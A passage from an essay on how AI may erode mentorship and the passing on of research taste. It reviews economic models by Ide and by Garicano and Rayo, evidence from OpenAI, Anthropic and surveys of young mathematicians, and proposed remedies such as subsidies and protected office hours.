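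A research trainee similarly cleans a dataset or runs experiments for her mentor in exchange for an hour a week discussing what she found. AI has sharply lowered the cost of getting that work done, as Raffel's cheap fifteen-minute experiments show.

She also learns from the work, because it puts her beside an expert as he makes decisions. A new technology can take her out of that position even if the expert is still happy to teach. Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes such a case, drawing on two years of observing surgeons and on interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee takes part from the start and gradually does more. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon sits at a console and controls the instruments alone. Trainees had a much smaller role, and only a minority became competent. Those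 who did had often specialized early, rehearsed outside the operating room, or operated with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

The surgical robots were not AI, and surgeons have to protect patients, which gives them a reason to keep beginners off the controls. Research mentors lack that reason, since a bad experiment seldom hurts anyone. But the surgeons taught less because they no longer needed help, not because they had decided to stop teaching.

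### When the best experts need fewer trainees

Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, works out how such a change could affect a whole economy over several generations. In his model, revised in June 2026, everyone is first a trainee and then an expert. Experts differ in skill, and anyone can see how skilled each one is. But the knowledge behind the skill is tacit, so a trainee can get it only by working for an expert who has it. She then becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.

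Each expert can run one project, which consists of a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do the tasks they can, and trainees do the rest. Each project needs n trainees, so n is the expert's span of control. Each generation has as many trainees as experts, so if n is greater than one, only the most skilled 1/n of the experts get trainees. The least skilled member of the next generation will therefore be as good as the least skilled expert who taught anyone.

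How far this floor rises depends on how rare great skill is. A simple case is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional people. The share of experts whose skill exceeds q is then

(x/q)^α

where x is the lowest skill in the current generation, and a larger α means that exceptional people are rarer. Setting this share equal to 1/n gives the skill of the weakest expert who still teaches:

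q = x · n^(1/α)

So the floor rises by a factor of n^(1/α) every generation, and in the long run output grows at the same rate. If α = 2 and each project needs four trainees, the top quarter of experts teach and the floor doubles each generation. If machines take over one trainee's tasks, each project needs three, so the top third teach and the floor rises by a factor of only √3, or about 1.73. After ten generations, the floor would be 1,024 times its starting level in the first case and 243 times in the second.

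In a generation of 1,200 experts and 1,200 trainees, 300 experts originally taught four trainees each. After the change, those experts need only three each, and the other 300 trainees go to 100 weaker experts who previously taught nobody. All 1,200 trainees still have work, so counting junior jobs alone would not reveal a problem. But a quarter of the trainees now learn from someone worse, and they will be worse mentors themselves.

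At first, things even improve. The machines do their tasks better than trainees did, and 100 more experts are running projects. With these numbers, Ide's formula for output after t generations, relative to what it would have been without the new machines, becomes

1.155 · k · 0.866^t

where k is how many times more productive a machine is than a trainee. If k is 2, output more than doubles at once and falls behind only in the sixth generation. If k is 1.1, output rises by 27% but falls behind in the second. Machines that are barely better than trainees therefore do the most harm. If a generation of researchers lasts ten years, the loss takes sixty years to appear in the first case, by which time AI will presumably have changed research in ways that the model leaves out.

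Trainees would like to prevent this, because training with one of the best experts is worth a lot to them later. But they have no savings, and banks won't lend against what they learn because it can't be repossessed, so the most they can offer is to work for free. Once an expert gains more from using a machine than from an unpaid trainee, the expert stops offering the place, even if the trainee loses more than the expert gains. Ide shows that this can leave society as a whole worse off if people give enough weight to the future.

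The result reverses if AI lets the best experts take on more projects. An expert who used to run one project with four trainees might now run an average of one and a half projects with three trainees each, and so teach 4.5 people. The floor would then rise by a factor of about 2.12 per generation, faster than before. In this example, the expert has to run at least a third more projects to make up for needing one fewer trainee on each.

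That depends on how the expert spends his time. If machines are hardly better than trainees, using them saves him little time. Ide also finds that the saving is too small if the hours of supervision add up, because each trainee then comes with more machine work for the expert to check. He needs to save a lot of time on the whole project, including the part that trainees still do. AI could also create new work that only people can do, which would raise n directly. Automating tasks that never brought trainees into contact with the expert doesn't harm learning.

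### How well the model fits research

Some evidence from research careers suggests that a first position matters as much as Ide assumes. Ide cites Paul Oyer's finding that economists who looked for academic jobs in bad years started at lower-ranked departments and were still publishing less long afterwards. Lower-ranked departments also give people less time and money for research, so Oyer's result does not isolate the effect of colleagues' judgment.

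Two assumptions fit research badly. The first is that a trainee learns everything her mentor knows, no matter how many other trainees he has. In several of the career studies, people did better when their mentor had fewer trainees. Ide considers this in an extension, where the remaining trainees can learn more in a smaller group, which offsets some of the loss.

The model's other assumption is that everyone can see who the best experts are. In alignment research, trainees can see only who is famous, because there is no settled record of whose taste was right. Moving some trainees from the 300 best-known mentors to 100 others might therefore do little harm. It might even help, because the field would draw on 400 people's judgment and a mistake shared by the famous mentors would spread less widely. The model leaves out this benefit because its skilled experts are never wrong.

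### A floor and a ceiling

In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Garicano and his fellow economist Luis Rayo model one senior training one junior, who can neither pay in advance nor make a binding promise to pay later. The senior therefore teaches slowly, so that the junior keeps working to learn the rest. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the effect of AI as a race between a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor by doing the simplest work almost for free, so a junior has to know more before he is useful. It may also raise the ceiling by making a fully trained person more productive.

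AI's effect on the profitability of training someone depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which the latest version of the paper defines as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. (An earlier version divided by the output of AI alone, and Kellogg Insight uses that definition.) If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

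A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces Y a year, and both people discount future income at a yearly rate r. The senior teaches for T years and keeps everything the junior produces in that time. The junior could leave after t years and live on what he can already produce, y(t). He stays only if

y(t) ≤ Y · e^(−r(T − t))

The senior wants him productive as early as possible, so she teaches as fast as this condition allows, and the two sides become equal. Each year's output, discounted back to the start, is then worth Y · e^(−rT), and the whole period is worth

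T · Y · e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. The junior then begins with just enough knowledge to produce Y/e, or about 37% of what he will produce at the end.

If r is 20% and Y is 100, training lasts five years, starts at an output of 37 and is worth 184 to the senior. AI that can produce 30 on its own changes nothing, because the junior already starts above that. If AI can produce 60, the senior must first teach the junior enough to beat it, which leaves her less to sell. The ratio of a trained person's output to AI's is then 100/60, or 1.67, so training shrinks to about two and a half years and its value to her falls to 153. If AI reaches 90, training lasts about six months and is worth 47, which may not justify the trouble of taking him on. Garicano and Rayo warn that further advances in this range threaten "wholesale career collapse". But if AI stays at 60 and doubles what a trained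 person can produce, the ratio rises to 3.3, and training goes back to five years and is worth 368.

Nobody has measured this ratio for research, and it could be high or low. An experienced researcher who directs dozens of agents well may be far more productive than one who works alone. But agents are already good at running experiments and weaker at choosing them, so to outperform AI, a novice may need to start with some of the research taste she came to learn.

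### Who pays in research

Firms have to recover the cost of training from the trainee's work, but in research a grant or fellowship can support a trainee who produces nothing her mentor needs. This avoids the central problem in both models and makes a collapse of the kind Garicano and Rayo describe less likely in alignment research, where many newcomers arrive through fellowships.

One weakness of outside money is that it pays for the trainee's time more easily than for the mentor's. A mentor can spend a free hour with a fellow or with agents at no cost to himself, and the agents may produce more within the week. At OpenAI in mid-August 2026, agents worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization. Someone with that much help will take on a trainee mainly because he wants to teach or wants a future colleague. Many people evidently still want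 to mentor, since MATS now turns away most mentor applicants.

Funders can also withdraw grants. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion of research grants in early 2025, affecting about 3,800 projects. AI may give funders another reason to cut funding. One of the young mathematicians imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc grant of $40,000 a year, and did not trust the administrator to choose well.

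### Signs from inside two AI companies

If AI is weakening the exchange, the effect should appear first where researchers use AI most. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that were not working. These teams noticed attendance falling during 2026, and one stopped holding sessions. Fortune (2026) reported that several had stopped, but OpenAI's account mentions only one. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as the company knows, they were not asking them in another channel run by people instead.

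OpenAI presents this as good news, and it may be. Most of the questions were probably about infrastructure, and a researcher who gets a crashed job running again in five minutes has missed nothing she needed to learn. But people who come with a technical question sometimes stay to talk about the experiment, and an expert who looks at a failed run may ask why the researcher chose to run it. OpenAI did not record what else people discussed in these sessions, so nobody knows how much of this kind of advice they included.

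The team's choice to spend its free time improving its systems is more informative, because Ide's hopeful case requires experts to use the time AI saves them to work with more trainees. This is one small example of experts using it for something else.

An Anthropic employee said work there had run on a "gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script running, in which each favor created a little debt and made two people more aware of each other. Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee called every such request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". This is one anonymous person's impression, which the company chose to publish, and the favors may mostly have passed between equals rather than from mentors. Still, the employee identifies a loss that is easy to overlook, because each decision to ask Claude is sensible on its own.

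The company's description of a normal career suggests which work trainees could lose first. New employees carry out tasks that others specify, such as fixing a broken button. Later they receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude now does much of the first kind of work and a growing share of the second. The Liberian tailors' apprentices became familiar with the garment by sewing on buttons before anyone let them cut cloth. A company that automates its simplest tasks has to find another way for beginners to become familiar with the work as a whole.

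### Junior hiring

Ide reviews statistics on jobs from the wider economy. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that did not, while senior employment stayed the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no such effect on senior workers.

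Other researchers disagree. Johnston and Makridis found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI seemed to displace young people in administrative jobs but to help them in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that many workers used chatbots and had reorganized their tasks, with little measurable effect on earnings.

Even the studies that found a fall do not test Ide's main idea, because they do not follow young workers to their next jobs. He cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, as he would expect, but these are anecdotes. The studies also do not cover doctoral students or research fellows, whose numbers depend on grants and admissions committees. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, argues that universities react slowly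 and that a fall in graduate enrollment may be five to seven years away. A steady number of doctoral students today is therefore weak evidence that enrollment will not fall later.

### What young mathematicians say

Mathematics is the field where AI has advanced furthest into research. Brandenberger and colleagues at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 85% were graduate students. Of all respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

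If the trainees who said they were less likely to stay in mathematics do leave, the field will have fewer mentors in twenty years as well as fewer trainees now. But someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% would have given the same answer as someone who has started applying for jobs at banks. Brandenberger and colleagues say their survey is not rigorous data collection. It spread through email lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds of further solutions on October 6, and opinions may have shifted since. The reporter for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* talked to more than 20 mathematicians and was surprised that many were optimistic.

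Young scientists' plans can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. After the American funding cuts, Azoulay and colleagues found that the share of young biomedical scientists who expected to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than six months earlier. They received 916 responses. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that they had contacted more than 13,000 people. The survey has the same weakness as the mathematicians', because anxious people may have been the most likely to reply.

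In written comments, one of the mathematicians surveyed reported often seeing professors push AI on students and refer them to it when they had asked for help from a person. Another had repeatedly received AI-generated proofs to check from professors, and felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker". A student given this task still works for an expert but sees little of how the expert thinks.

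Several respondents had become wary of talking about unfinished work. One described a laboratory that presented a problem its members had agreed to solve mostly without AI. A visiting graduate student who heard the presentation later sent the head of the laboratory an AI-generated proof. Another used to love sharing work in progress but was now afraid to. This wariness could matter as much as the loss of routine tasks, because people learn taste largely from conversations about unfinished work.

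One respondent found AI probably at least as helpful as an advisor, and another liked not having to wait for the next meeting to clear up a question about a paper. A third got stuck less often but had missed some obvious observations that the AI had not suggested, and found it hard to keep looking for ideas after already having five. Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the comments, chosen at random, so these were not published for being striking. They still cannot show how common any of these experiences is.

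### Proposed remedies

The mathematician whose first paper began with tedious calculations has the simplest proposal, which is to give a doctoral student a good small project even if ChatGPT could do it. This takes some of the mentor's time, and the student spends weeks on work that a machine could do in an hour. The experiments on skill loss suggest that doing such work by hand can teach more than delegating it. But the mathematician's calculations were valuable mainly because they came with conversations with a mentor. A student who does similar work alone, for someone who no longer needs the answer, may not have those conversations.

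Others want rules that favor work done without AI. According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), the mathematician Max Weinreich has called for departments to adopt anti-AI policies for student work, reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI, and give more credit for papers written without it. Under such rules, students who want to learn slowly would not have to compete with faster colleagues. But the rules would be hard to enforce. One survey respondent doubted that people were honest about how much they used AI, and many of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used it after being told not to. A student who followed the rules might also graduate without knowing how to direct the tools the rest of the field relies on.

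Ide suggests taxes or limits on some tools that automate entry-level work, subsidies for junior positions with good mentors, and public support for training modeled on medical residencies. He would use them only where there was evidence that a tool was doing enough harm, and nobody has such evidence yet for research. A subsidy seems safer than a tax, because the same tool can displace trainees in one laboratory and let another take on more. The subsidy would need to depend on who does the mentoring and for how many hours. Otherwise it could pay for the shift Ide fears, in which every trainee has a place but fewer learn from the best people.

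Rayo considers having trainees repay their employer by accepting lower pay for a long period after training, or having the government offer grants and loans. He thinks both are costly and prefers to change education so that people start work already able to do more than AI can. He would teach broad principles from several disciplines, which help people direct AI and judge its output. This would make juniors more valuable from their first day, but in research it would require universities to teach in lectures some of the judgment that people have so far learned from a mentor, and universities have not shown that they can do this.

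None of these proposals has been tested in a trial. The nearest thing to evidence is a study by Emanuel and colleagues, cited by Ide, of software engineers at a large American company. It used office closures and later return-to-office orders to compare engineers who worked near experienced colleagues with those who did not. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other companies were also more likely to hire them away, so the firm that trained them lost some of the benefit, as Becker would have predicted. That loss is not a problem for a grant-maker that wants to strengthen the whole field.

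Sitting together takes little effort and does not require anyone to give up AI. A research group could also keep its office hours after trainees stop bringing technical questions, and ask each trainee to bring two experiments she is choosing between. The group would need to reserve that hour in the experts' schedules, because the team at OpenAI quickly found another use for it.
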